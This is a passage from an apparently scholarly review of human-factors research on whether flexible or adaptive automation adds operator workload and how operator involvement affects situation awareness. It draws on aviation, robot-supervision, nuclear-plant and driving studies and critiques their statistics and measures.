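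Choosing a mode and instructing the flight computer before departure can give the crew hours of help. A late change from air traffic control may require them to do both again, with less time to finish and less time to benefit. Woods and colleagues found that when the pace rose, pilots tended to give up the more complex modes for simpler, more direct control, which they called "escaping" from the flight computer. This limits the extra work, but the pilots also lose the computer's help when they are busiest and have to switch methods during the approach.

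The surgical pumps had the same fault. Physicians used them most intensively while taking patients off the heart-lung machine, one of the most demanding parts of the operation. The pumps were also hardest to troubleshoot then and gave the most alarms.

The evidence on total workload is less clear. In the Flight Safety Foundation study, pilots were evenly divided, and many said they had never been so busy. The study also describes a simulator experiment by Wiener and others in which crews flew the same scenario in either a DC-9 or an MD-88, its computerised successor. The MD-88 crews reported a slightly higher workload, but the two cockpits differed in more than their flexibility. About ten years after Wiener's 757 study, the pilots surveyed by Hutchins (1999) liked automation even more than Wiener's had, but agreed more strongly that programming it was a distraction from flying. Hutchins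 suggested that denser traffic might have forced them to reprogram more often in flight, or that the two airlines had different policies.

Clumsy automation may make little difference to an operator's total workload, because the work it saves in quiet periods can offset the work it adds in busy ones. To find out whether a system is clumsy, researchers need to measure workload in each phase of the job separately.

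### Whether operators can ignore optional features

One objection is that an optional feature can never add work, because anyone who finds it too much effort won't use it.

The objection is largely right when the operator can decide once and for all. A pilot who has decided to fly by hand doesn't have to think about the autopilot again until conditions change. Physicians did something similar with a new patient monitor in heart surgery, which combined many separate instruments on one screen. Woods and colleagues report that they kept to a fixed layout, learned a few set routines to avoid getting lost in the menus, and tried to make adjustments in quiet periods. But the physicians had to devise these habits, and windows on the screen could still cover readings they needed. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, a study of new computer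 equipment in heart surgery, found that users changed both the system and their own tasks to make the two fit.

A fixed rule works less well when the best choice varies from case to case. Suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to consider an option that would save 20 seconds in one case out of ten. Considering it every time takes 30 seconds over ten cases and saves only 20, so the operator would save time by never considering it. But if that one case is an emergency in which the option prevents an accident, the operator cannot adopt that rule and has to spend 3 seconds considering the option in all ten cases.

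Employers and investigators also hold operators responsible for the outcome, even when the equipment is badly suited to the job, according to Woods and colleagues. If a crew flies an approach in a basic mode and misses an altitude, an investigator may ask why they did not use the flight computer, a question that a crew without one would never face. A careful pilot may therefore think about whether to use the computer on every approach, even when the right choice is not to use it.

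## Experiments that compare flexible and fixed automation

A direct test of the paradox would compare people's workload when they do the same job with fixed automation and with flexible automation. The experiments that come closest used RoboFlag, a computer game in which one person commands a team of robots and tries to capture the flag of an equally large opposing team. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) describes three of them.

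Participants commanded up to eight simulated robots through Playbook, a simple delegation interface named after a sports team's book of approved plays. They could choose each waypoint a robot should travel to, which is close to manual control. They could also call a play, a preset behaviour such as patrolling a border, and leave the robot to carry it out.

In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened their missions. In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, but their rated workload rose slightly.

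That small rise fits the paradox, since a participant with both methods could have used plays alone and kept the workload of the simpler interface. The rise may have come from the effort of choosing between methods, from steering by hand, which people limited to plays never have to do, or from both. A participant who steered by waypoints for a fifth of the game might have reported more work even if choosing took no effort. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare people who did similar amounts of steering.

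### Eight interfaces and two team sizes

The third experiment varied flexibility in more detail. Furukawa, who worked on the experiment, describes its eight interfaces in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005). They differed in how much a single command covered and how many robots received it. The broadest command, a "superplay", combined several plays into an attack, a defence or a mixture of the two.

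| Commands available | One robot at a time | Whole team at once | Any group the operator selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
| Plays | Restricted | | Flexible |
| Superplays | | Restricted | Flexible |
| All three | | | Flexible (most flexible interface) |

Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when there were four robots, but not when there were eight. They also rated their workload higher with eight robots than with four, and higher with the three waypoint-only interfaces than with the four that offered only plays or only superplays.

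The workload comparison between waypoints and plays sets manual control against automated control. It omits the interface with all three kinds of command, which matters most for the paradox. "Flexible" also has two meanings here. An interface that let an operator give waypoints to any group of robots was flexible, but it had no plays for delegating work. Only the interface with all three kinds of command let an operator switch between manual control and automation during a game.

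A larger team gives the operator of a flexible interface many more possible commands. Four robots can form 2⁴ − 1 = 15 different groups, and eight can form 2⁸ − 1 = 255. With three plays to choose from, that makes 45 possible commands for the small team and 765 for the large one. An operator who can only give superplays to the whole team has three commands for either team size. No operator considers all 765 commands, and often only the size of a group matters, but even then the number of choices doubles from 12 to 24.

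This could explain why the advantage disappeared, and Furukawa likewise suggests that managing a fully flexible interface took too much work with eight robots. But the opposing team also grew from four robots to eight, so participants had more attackers to watch and less time for each decision. This may have hurt performance separately from any effort spent choosing between commands.

### A simulation of the operators

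Furukawa tested the workload explanation with a computer model of the person playing the game. The simulated operator repeatedly recognises the state of play, decides what to do and gives a command. The model draws the duration of each task at random from a bell-shaped distribution. Each task makes demands on five resources: vision, hearing, thought, movement and speech. The model adds up these demands over 60 simulated seconds. Furukawa ran it 1,000 times for each combination of interface and team size, or 16,000 times in all.

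The results depend partly on an assumption about how likely the operator is to need to step in, for example by giving some robots a new play after a superplay turns out to be a poor choice. Furukawa assumed that this was less likely with more automated commands and more likely with more robots.

| Command | Whole team, 4 robots | Whole team, 8 robots | Selected group, 4 robots | Selected group, 8 robots |
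|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Play | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Superplay | 0.0375 | 0.075 (printed as 0.75) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The printed value of 0.75 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.075. Every other probability doubles when the team grows from four robots to eight, and doubling 0.0375 gives 0.075. A probability of 0.75 would also have given the simulated operator a lot of work with that interface, but Furukawa found the model's workload there was much lower than people's ratings.

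The other assumption is that decisions take longer when there are more options. With the most flexible interface, the simulated operator chooses among waypoints, plays and superplays, decides how many robots should receive the command, and then gives it.

The model's workload estimates were higher with eight robots than with four, and were high for the most flexible interface, particularly with eight robots. Furukawa reports that these results closely matched the participants' ratings and concludes that they may support the idea of a trade-off between flexibility and workload.

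The second assumption builds part of that result into the model. Suppose a decision places a load of 6 units on the operator. If it takes 2 seconds, it adds 2 × 6 = 12 units to the total, and if it takes 4 seconds, it adds 24. Assuming that decisions take longer on the interface with more options therefore gives its operator more work, unless something offsets the increase. In this model, superplays could have offset it because they need fewer interventions. The simulation shows that, under plausible assumptions, the extra work of choosing can outweigh the work saved by intervening less, much as the invented figures for fixed and flexible robots did in the previous section, but it cannot show that real operators take longer to decide.

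The match with the ratings also needed an adjustment. In the first runs, the workload for the two whole-team interfaces was much too low. Furukawa reran these with the intervention probabilities for selected groups, which improved the fit. The change was reasonable, because a poor plan may need correcting however many robots receive it. But Furukawa made it after seeing the ratings, so the improved fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

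Statistical significance means little in a simulation like this, because the modeller can add runs until even a small difference is significant. The effect of team size was highly significant (F = 60.3, with 15,996 degrees of freedom for error), but with 8,000 runs for each team size, that F value corresponds to a difference of only about 0.12 standard deviations of the random variation between runs.

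### When the machine makes the change

In RoboFlag, the operator decided when to use automation. Several other experiments with unmanned vehicles tested adaptive automation, in which the system decides. In most of them, adaptive automation gave operators no more work than fixed automation.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports an experiment in which 16 young adults did four tasks during simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets seen from an unmanned aircraft, helped a ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for symbols that moved.

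The participants flew some missions without help. In others, an automatic target-recognition system came on halfway through and took over identifying targets. In the adaptive missions, the system came on at the same point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four movements on the map. After each mission, participants rated their overall workload from 0 to 100.

The average rating was 42.5 without automation, 32.5 with fixed automation and 23.8 with adaptive automation. All three differences were statistically significant. The result seems to contradict the paradox, since workload was 8.7 points lower with the more flexible system than with the fixed one.

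But the fixed and adaptive systems behaved almost identically. Participants flew 64 adaptive missions, four each, and the target-recognition system came on in all but four. In the other 60, participants received the same help at the same moment as with fixed automation, so better timing can hardly explain a difference of this size. Participants also noticed more movements on the map with adaptive automation, even when the researchers excluded those who had not received help. Something other than timing probably contributed to the difference, but the experiment does not show what.

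De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) made the two kinds of automation differ more, and used a more realistic simulation with both air and ground vehicles (listed in ScienceGate's *adaptive aiding*). Participants worked without automated target recognition, with it on all the time, or with an adaptive version that came on only when they had many vehicles to supervise. They reported the lowest workload with the adaptive version, and more trust in the automation and confidence in themselves. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the accuracy and speed of detection did not differ.

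One possible reason is that the aid was imperfect, so participants had to check its results. When they had few vehicles to supervise, they may have found it easier to identify the targets themselves than to check the aid's results. An adaptive aid that stays off in those periods saves them the checking. Kirlik's analysis of the autopilot in the scout helicopter follows the same reasoning, that an aid is worth using only when it saves more work than it creates.

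In *Adaptive Automation Effects On Operator Performance During A Reconnaissance Mission*, Cosenzo, Chen and colleagues (2010) had students supervise a simulated ground vehicle while looking for threats. The adaptive system gave more or less help depending on the number of targets on the display. When the mission became easier, participants detected threats better with adaptive automation than with fixed automation or none. When it became harder, their detection suffered less with adaptive than with fixed automation, but no less than without automation. Their workload scores on the NASA Task Load Index did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The researchers suggested that even the easier periods may have been too demanding for a difference to appear.

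In two experiments described by O'Hara and Higgins, Calhoun and colleagues compared fixed automation with adaptive automation, which increased when an operator's performance fell below a threshold and decreased when it recovered. Participants supervised several simulated aircraft. In the first experiment, they rated their workload lower with adaptive automation. In the second, workload ratings were again lower with adaptive automation, but the difference was not significant.

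Hilburn and colleagues (1997) studied military air traffic controllers who used a computer aid to plan aircraft descents. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reports that the controllers' pupils and heart rhythms indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. The study is valuable because it used trained controllers and did not rely on them to judge their own workload.

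Li and colleagues (2013) had students move a simulated robot arm with automation that could change its level in response to their performance. The students could also change the level themselves or override a change the automation had made. O'Hara and Higgins report that this mixed system generally led to better performance and lower workload than the alternatives, which included a fixed division of work.

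| Study | Who or what changed the automation | Workload compared with fixed automation |
|---|---|---|
| Hilburn and colleagues (1997) | Amount of air traffic | Lower |
| Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) | Operator's performance | Lower |
| Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) | Number of targets | No significant difference |
| Calhoun and colleagues (2011) | Operator's performance | Lower |
| De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) | Number of vehicles | Lower |
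| Calhoun and colleagues (2012) | Operator's performance | Lower, but not significantly |
| Li and colleagues (2013) | Operator or operator's performance | Lower |

None of the seven experiments found a higher workload with flexible automation. This is good reason to doubt that flexible automation always means more work than fixed automation, but most of the experiments left out the features that should cause the extra work. In the two target-recognition experiments, for example, the system turned a single aid on or off, so participants had two configurations to learn and no options to compare. A pilot who has five ways to change altitude, or a RoboFlag player with three kinds of command, has much more to know and decide.

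### The nuclear regulator's review

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed much of this research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They use "adaptive automation" for systems that either the operator or the machine can change, and "static automation" for fixed automation. They concluded that workload with adaptive automation is likely to be lower than in manual work but higher than with static automation.

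The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the studies in the review do not support the second part, the paradox, well. The review includes every study in the table except Hilburn's, so four of its comparisons found a lower workload with flexible automation, one found a reduction that was not statistically significant, and one found no significant difference.

O'Hara and Higgins give reasons that are more persuasive than the count. They explain that the operator may have to make each change or work out what the machine has changed. According to the review, triggers other than an operator's command add little workload because they require no action from the operator. The conclusion therefore fits adaptable automation better than adaptive automation, although most of the studies tested the adaptive kind.

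Some experiments in the review did find drawbacks when automation changed. Taylor and colleagues (2013) had students drive a simulated ground vehicle, detect threats and watch a map for changes. Automation worked well when it helped with the kind of thinking the task demanded. Otherwise it was much less useful and sometimes raised workload, which Taylor and colleagues attributed to distraction. In a study similar to Cosenzo's, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching between levels of automation hurt performance when participants were already busy.

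Di Nocera and colleagues (2007) isolated the disruption caused by switching between manual and automatic control. They used the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. The automation projected each block onto the bottom of the screen. Switching in either direction interrupted the mental work of rotating the blocks. However, the switches followed a timetable, so many may have come at bad moments, which a well-designed adaptive system would try to avoid.

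The timing of help can make a large difference. Sebok and colleagues (2003) gave students help with a tracking task whenever electrical signals from their brains indicated a rising workload. A second group received help on the first group's schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked better and reported a lower workload than the other two. This comparison shows the value of timing more clearly than the 2009 experiment, because the first two groups received the same help at different moments in their own work. The 2003 experiment did not compare flexible automation with an aid that stays on throughout.

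More options may also improve performance when they include a better form of automation. Shaw and colleagues (2010) had students control three simulated aircraft. One version allowed only manual control, another added scripts that could carry out part of a task, and a third added fully autonomous operation, with human approval for launching weapons. Performance, measured by the share of targets tracked and the time taken to deal with an unexpected event, improved with each added option. The researchers suggested that having more options helped participants manage their workload, but neither of these measures directly records workload. The version with the most options also offered the highest degree of automation, so the improvement could have come from the autonomy instead of the choice.

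### Small samples and short practice

Most participants in the studies that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed were students with little training, working with greatly simplified systems. In the 2009 experiment, the session lasted about two hours. The 12 missions took one hour, which left about an hour for instructions, practice and everything else. The experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study, by comparison, averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits.

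Experiments with little practice time probably overestimate the work of choosing, because people decide faster once they know their options. A RoboFlag player with a hundred hours of experience might recognise a situation and call the right play at once. That player would still have to keep track of what eight robots were doing, so practice might remove only some of the extra work.

Simplified systems may have the opposite effect, leading experiments to underestimate the work involved in using a real flight computer or control room. RoboFlag offered only three plays and three superplays, which participants could learn quickly, and none had the hidden exceptions that surprised pilots of the Boeing 737-300. The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from these studies which is larger.

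Small samples make modest effects hard to detect. Suppose 16 people each try two systems, and the difference between their two workload scores varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 12 points. The experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 9 points, or three-quarters of the standard deviation, but would usually miss one of 3 points. A non-significant result in a small study therefore does not rule out a small increase in workload like the one Parasuraman and colleagues found in the second RoboFlag experiment.

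Small studies can also make effects look larger than they are. If the true difference is 3 points, a small experiment will reach statistical significance only if it happens to measure a much bigger difference. A reader who sees only the significant results will overestimate the effect. This applies both to the reductions in workload under adaptive automation and to the increases under adaptable automation.

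The workload ratings are also open to bias. Participants usually know whether they have several options or one, and someone who has just struggled with an unfamiliar menu may rate the whole game as harder. Hilburn's physical measures avoid this problem, but the RoboFlag comparison relied on ratings. Adding a secondary task could help show whether players really had less spare capacity with the most flexible interface.

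Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called the RoboFlag evidence preliminary. They wanted to know whether delegation would still help operators under high workload and stress. There was already some reason to doubt that it would, because in the eight-robot games the flexible interfaces lost their advantage as the job became harder.

Vogl and colleagues' more recent experiment used professional aviators, but its workload result is about the displays of an adaptive system, so it doesn't show whether a fixed system would have given the aviators less work. A stronger test would give experienced operators weeks of practice with both kinds of automation, keep the amount of hand control the same, and measure workload separately in quiet and busy periods.

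## How staying involved preserves situation awareness

A workload score measures the effort of running a flexible system, but not what the operator may gain from that effort. An operator who has to choose a method, instruct the machine and check the result has to keep paying attention to what is happening, and so may notice trouble sooner than one who only watches.

An operator who only watches a machine control a process may be slow to notice a failure and may not know how to respond. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The loop is the cycle of observing a process, deciding what to do, acting, and observing the effect. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific in the 1980s. One engine gradually lost power, but the pilot did not realise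 because the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered. A pilot flying by hand would have had to make the same corrections, and would probably have noticed them increasing.

### Why choosing improves awareness

A pilot who has to choose between two ways of descending needs to know the aircraft's altitude, speed and distance from the runway, and to predict what each method would do. Afterwards, the pilot can compare the prediction with what happened. The choice therefore exercises all three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. A pilot who only watches the automation descend could also do all of this, but might look at the same displays without taking in the readings or thinking ahead.

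Choosing may also help people remember. People remember words they produce themselves better than words they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Onnasch and colleagues, whose meta-analysis of 18 studies came up earlier, suggest that operators likewise keep a better grasp of a situation when they choose the actions themselves.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, did some or all of the decision-making. When the expert system failed, participants had to decide for themselves. Poor awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss was most likely caused by the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

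Onnasch and colleagues put a number on this pattern using Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It takes every pair of automation levels and checks whether the one with more automation also ranks higher on the result. Without ties, the formula is

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Three levels form three pairs, so two agreements and one disagreement give a tau of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A tau of 1 means the result always rises with automation, and −1 means it always falls.

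For Endsley and Kiris's experiment, tau was −0.84 both for awareness and for performance after the failure. For reported workload it was 0, because the differences were not statistically significant. Participants who stayed more involved were more aware but did not report significantly more work, so staying involved may not always add much work.

Operators who stay involved can still lose situation awareness. Besides low involvement, the National Academies list poor feedback from the machine and the difficulty of staying vigilant as causes. The physicians who used automatic drug pumps in heart surgery were busy with them throughout, but the pumps did not display their mode, so the physicians could still miss that one was running.

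### How much awareness is enough

An operator's awareness is adequate if it is enough to notice a failure and take over in the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time available

The crew at Bangalore correctly understood their situation ten seconds before impact, but this was too late because the engines needed longer than that to recover.

Schwarz cites data suggesting that after a highly automated system has been driving a car, the driver may need about 15 seconds to take back control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car fully. At 30 metres a second, a typical motorway speed, a driver has only 5 seconds to avoid an obstacle 150 metres ahead, and so needs to know the traffic situation before the automation fails. A plant operator with 20 minutes before a tank overheats may have time to work out the situation from the beginning. Extra workload that keeps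 an operator aware is therefore more useful in the car than in the plant.

*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) distinguishes awareness of the surroundings, of the task and of the automation. An operator can know exactly what a process is doing and still be wrong about what the automation will do next. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on takeoff from Detroit with its flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that add lift at low speed, in the wrong position. The crew did not know this, or that the automatic warning that should have alerted them was not working. They had been relying on simple automation, which can also put operators out of the loop.

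Flexible automation might make operators more aware of the system they control but less aware of the automation itself. Choosing how to descend makes a pilot think about the aircraft, but each extra mode gives the pilot more to know about the automation. Experience of several ways of working may help operators understand the automation. In a study by Ryser (2003) that O'Hara and Higgins describe, trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant. One group trained mainly by hand, another mainly with high automation, and a third with different levels in different trials. The third group understood the role of the automation best. However, the level of automation did not change during a trial, so these trainees did not have to keep track of changes while they worked.

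O'Hara and Higgins found that many experiments do not report whether they measured awareness of the process, of the automation, or of both. This makes it hard to tell whether an apparent gain in one came with a loss in the other.

### When automation fails

Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and averaged the tau values across studies.

| Result | Number of studies | Average tau with degree of automation |
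|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped in routine work but hurt when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the way taller trees fall further. On average, awareness fell with more automation, but this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and the individual studies were mixed. Awareness fell in five studies, did not change significantly in four and rose in two.

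The damage seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In studies of such automation, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six studies measured this. The figure therefore gives only weak support to the idea that choosing actions keeps people aware.

An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2001), also described by O'Hara and Higgins, suggests how operators lose situation awareness. Students managed faults in a simulated environmental control system with the help of a program. At the lowest level of automation, the program guided them in finding a fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and at the highest it also carried them out unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In the 10% of trials when the program gave no help, students who had been using the middle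 or highest level did worse than those who had been finding faults with guidance, partly because they had changed how they sampled information from the displays.

Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) found a similar trade-off between workload and awareness in a simulated nuclear plant. Graduate students shut down a reactor at one of five levels of automation, which differed in how much of the time the system was fully automatic. At the lowest level, the system gave guidance but the students did the tasks by hand. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced awareness.

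The clearest evidence that a period of involvement can help comes from a flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996). Participants without professional experience steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. One group had automatic monitoring throughout. In the other two, participants took over the monitoring for a period before it returned to automatic. The switch followed a fixed schedule in one of these groups and depended partly on the participant's performance in the other. When the automation later failed, participants who had monitored by hand were about 66% better at detecting the failures than those who had not. A gain of that size would mean, for example, catching 50 failures in 100 instead of 30.

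O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that specifically tested whether changing the division of work helps people deal with failures. The result also has two possible explanations. Participants may have stayed more alert after doing the task themselves, or learned what an engine fault looked like. Neither explanation requires a system with many options, so an operator of simple automation who regularly switched it off and did the job by hand might get the same benefit.

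### When involvement reduces understanding

If too much automation leaves operators out of the loop and too little leaves them with too much work, a middle level might be best. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls this a common assumption with mixed evidence. Kaber and Endsley tested it by dividing control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels between manual control and full automation.

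Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They had to eliminate the boxes before they arrived, but they could not catch them all, so they needed a strategy. In some trials, control returned to the student three times, for one minute each, as if the automation had failed. In others, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions about it.

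The students recovered best from failures when they had been helping to carry out the actions, for example by picking targets one at a time. But they understood the situation best at the levels where the computer chose the option or helped choose it, including full automation.

| Level | Who selected the option | Who carried it out | Understanding | Recovery after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Student | Student and computer | Poorer | Better |
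| Batch processing | Student | Computer, from a queue | Poorer | Worse |
| Automated decision making | Computer | Computer, from a queue | Better | Worse |

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the full account of this work, was one of the two studies where awareness rose with the degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues' tau for that relationship was 0.60.

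This result is evidence that choosing does not always improve awareness. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who had to monitor, devise a strategy and select targets had too little time to take in the screen. Choosing can make people think about the situation but also take time away from looking at it, and in a fast task the second effect may be larger. Flexible systems may carry the same risk under pressure, such as the RoboFlag interface that offered every kind of command, where workload was highest with eight robots.

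An operator can be deeply involved in planning ahead and still miss a current fault. Kaber and Endsley think that students who queued targets in advance were concentrating on future tasks and ignored what was happening at that moment, including the failure. The National Academies warn that delegation interfaces such as Playbook could have the same effect, because operators also hand over tasks in advance.

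The students faced three simulated failures in ten minutes, so they had good reason to expect them. Real operators may go years without one. The experiment is probably better evidence of how people cope with a handover than of how they notice a rare fault.

A later experiment suggests that designers may be able to adjust workload and awareness separately. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people did a similar simulation while also watching a gauge. The automation ran at one of five levels, for anywhere from none to all of the time. The share of time under automation mainly affected workload, while the level of automation had more effect on awareness. Periods of automation might therefore give an operator some relief without reducing awareness as much as a higher level would.

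### Work that requires no thought

An operator can be busy without thinking about the state of the system. Someone who approves every action with the same click may get faster at it without learning anything about the actions. Kaber and Endsley use the term "passive information processor" for an operator whose role is to understand what another controller is doing and accept or reject it. But an operator can accept a recommendation without understanding it, and if the machine is usually right, nothing will go wrong for a long time.

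In a study by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008), students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automatic aid that sometimes misdiagnosed faults. One version of the aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions that the student carried out by hand, and a third carried out the actions itself once the student approved. According to O'Hara and Higgins, participants followed wrong advice about half the time, at similar rates with all three versions. Manzey and colleagues attributed these errors to participants checking the aid less carefully against other information.

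Students who carried out the repairs by hand were much more involved than those who approved them, but were about as likely to follow bad advice. Neither group had to find out what was wrong. Doing the repairs by hand may still have helped preserve skill, since students showed some sign of skill loss when the automation acted for them.

NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, divides its automatic startup into sequences to keep operators involved. The operator verifies that each sequence went correctly before starting the next. This should maintain awareness if the operator has to read the plant's condition and compare it with an expected value. If the operator only has to see a green light and press "continue", the checkpoint may add work without adding much awareness. A designer could test whether a checkpoint maintains awareness by pausing a simulation after an approval and asking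 the operator what they had just approved.

Workload can also rise past the point where it helps awareness. O'Hara and Higgins cite Rusnock and Geiger (2013), who found that more automation could raise both workload and awareness or workload alone, depending on the demands of the task. High workload is therefore poor evidence that an operator is in the loop.

### Direct comparisons of flexible and fixed automation

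Most of the experiments so far compare more automation with less. Several of the unmanned-vehicle studies in the previous section come closer to testing the paradox, because they also measured awareness with both flexible and fixed automation.

In Parasuraman and colleagues' 2009 experiment, participants had better situation awareness with either fixed or adaptive automation than with none, but awareness did not differ significantly between the two kinds. In Cosenzo's study, awareness was also better with both kinds than with manual control when the mission became harder. De Visser and Parasuraman found better awareness with adaptive than with fixed automation. Calhoun and colleagues' participants rated their awareness higher with adaptive automation in both experiments, but the difference was not significant in the second.

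None of these five comparisons found poorer awareness with flexible automation. But the system made the changes, so participants did not gain awareness by thinking about which option to choose. Any gain more likely came from the automation taking over part of a demanding job, which left more attention for the rest. These studies therefore support flexible automation, but not the idea that its extra work keeps the operator aware. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared changes that the operator commanded with changes that performance triggered. Operator control improved performance and increased workload, but the study did not measure awareness.

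### A rating that subtracts demand

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that Taylor described in 1990, can hide the very benefit in question. The operator rates three things: how well they understood the situation, how much it demanded of their attention and how much attention they had to supply. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

If an operator rates two systems the same on understanding and supply, the one rated higher on demand always gets the lower score. The hypothetical ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, illustrate this.

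| | Understanding | Demand | Supply | SART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple automation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Flexible automation | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Simple automation, inattentive operator | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The operator of the flexible system understands the situation best but has the lowest score. To match the score of the attentive operator of the simple system, understanding would have to rise from 5 to 8, as much as demand does, but 8 is off the scale. Supply can make up some of the difference if a harder task makes people concentrate more, but it may not.

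The formula subtracts workload from awareness because someone with more demands than they can attend to may be about to lose track. But this makes the score unsuitable for testing whether higher workload goes with better awareness. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the understanding rating separately or by asking operators factual questions during a pause in the simulation.

The same bias cannot explain a result like the one Jou and colleagues found. Workload fell in their experiment, which would raise a SART score, yet awareness was poorer.

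### Students and licensed operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the laboratory findings apply to real operators. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their reply to David Kaber's defense of levels of automation as a tool for designers, points out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. One of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise.

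Three of the four studies measured awareness, and none found a significant effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of automation for the operating procedures. Awareness rose with automation, and the effect was large (partial eta squared was 0.30, meaning automation accounted for 30% of the variation left after removing other known sources). Neither workload nor task performance changed significantly.

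This seriously challenges any general rule that more automation means less awareness, but it is a weaker challenge to the idea that staying involved preserves awareness. Experienced operators may use the attention that automation frees to study the plant, while a student with a few hours' training may not know what else to look at. Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence also has limits. The meta-analysis counts every non-significant difference as zero, even if the study was too small to detect one. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but four studies are too few to settle the question.

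The two sides also disagree about what to do next. Kaber accepted that results had been inconsistent and proposed more detailed models. Jamieson and Skraaning think the concept of levels of automation may be at fault, because real systems combine many automatic functions that do not fit on one scale. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had tried to define fixed levels of automation for their pilots. The airlines later dropped the definitions and let pilots choose the combination of functions that suited the situation.

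Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that changes to the model could address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness. The National Academies describe further replies from Kaber and Endsley, who argue that levels can change during use and that designers have to decide how to share control whether or not they use the term "levels". That is true, but designers also need to know how each choice will affect awareness, and few experiments have tested this with experienced operators in complex jobs.

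### The automation conundrum

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. It resembles Bainbridge's irony that successful systems need the most training, but puts more emphasis on attention. An operator who has seen a machine work correctly a thousand times has little reason to check it again, and often has other work to do. The National Academies accept the conundrum as a general finding and add that intermediate levels of automation give better awareness than full automation, but usually not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

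Some drivers, like Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear operators, are an exception to the conundrum. According to de Winter and colleagues, automated driving can improve awareness if drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because not having to steer gives them more time to look around. An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers turned to other tasks. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the research as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. How people use the attention that automation frees seems to matter at least as much as the amount of automation.

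Even where the conundrum holds, more reliable automation can be safer, because the number of missed failures depends on how often the machine fails as well as on how likely the operator is to miss each failure. Suppose a machine fails 10 times a year and its operator misses 20% of the failures, or 2 a year. If a better machine fails once a year and the operator, now less attentive, misses 80% of failures, the average falls to 0.8 a year. But if the better machine fails 5 times a year and the operator still misses 80%, the average rises to 4 a year, twice as many as before. A modest gain in reliability can therefore do harm if it greatly reduces the operator's awareness.

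## Ways to lower the workload of flexible automation

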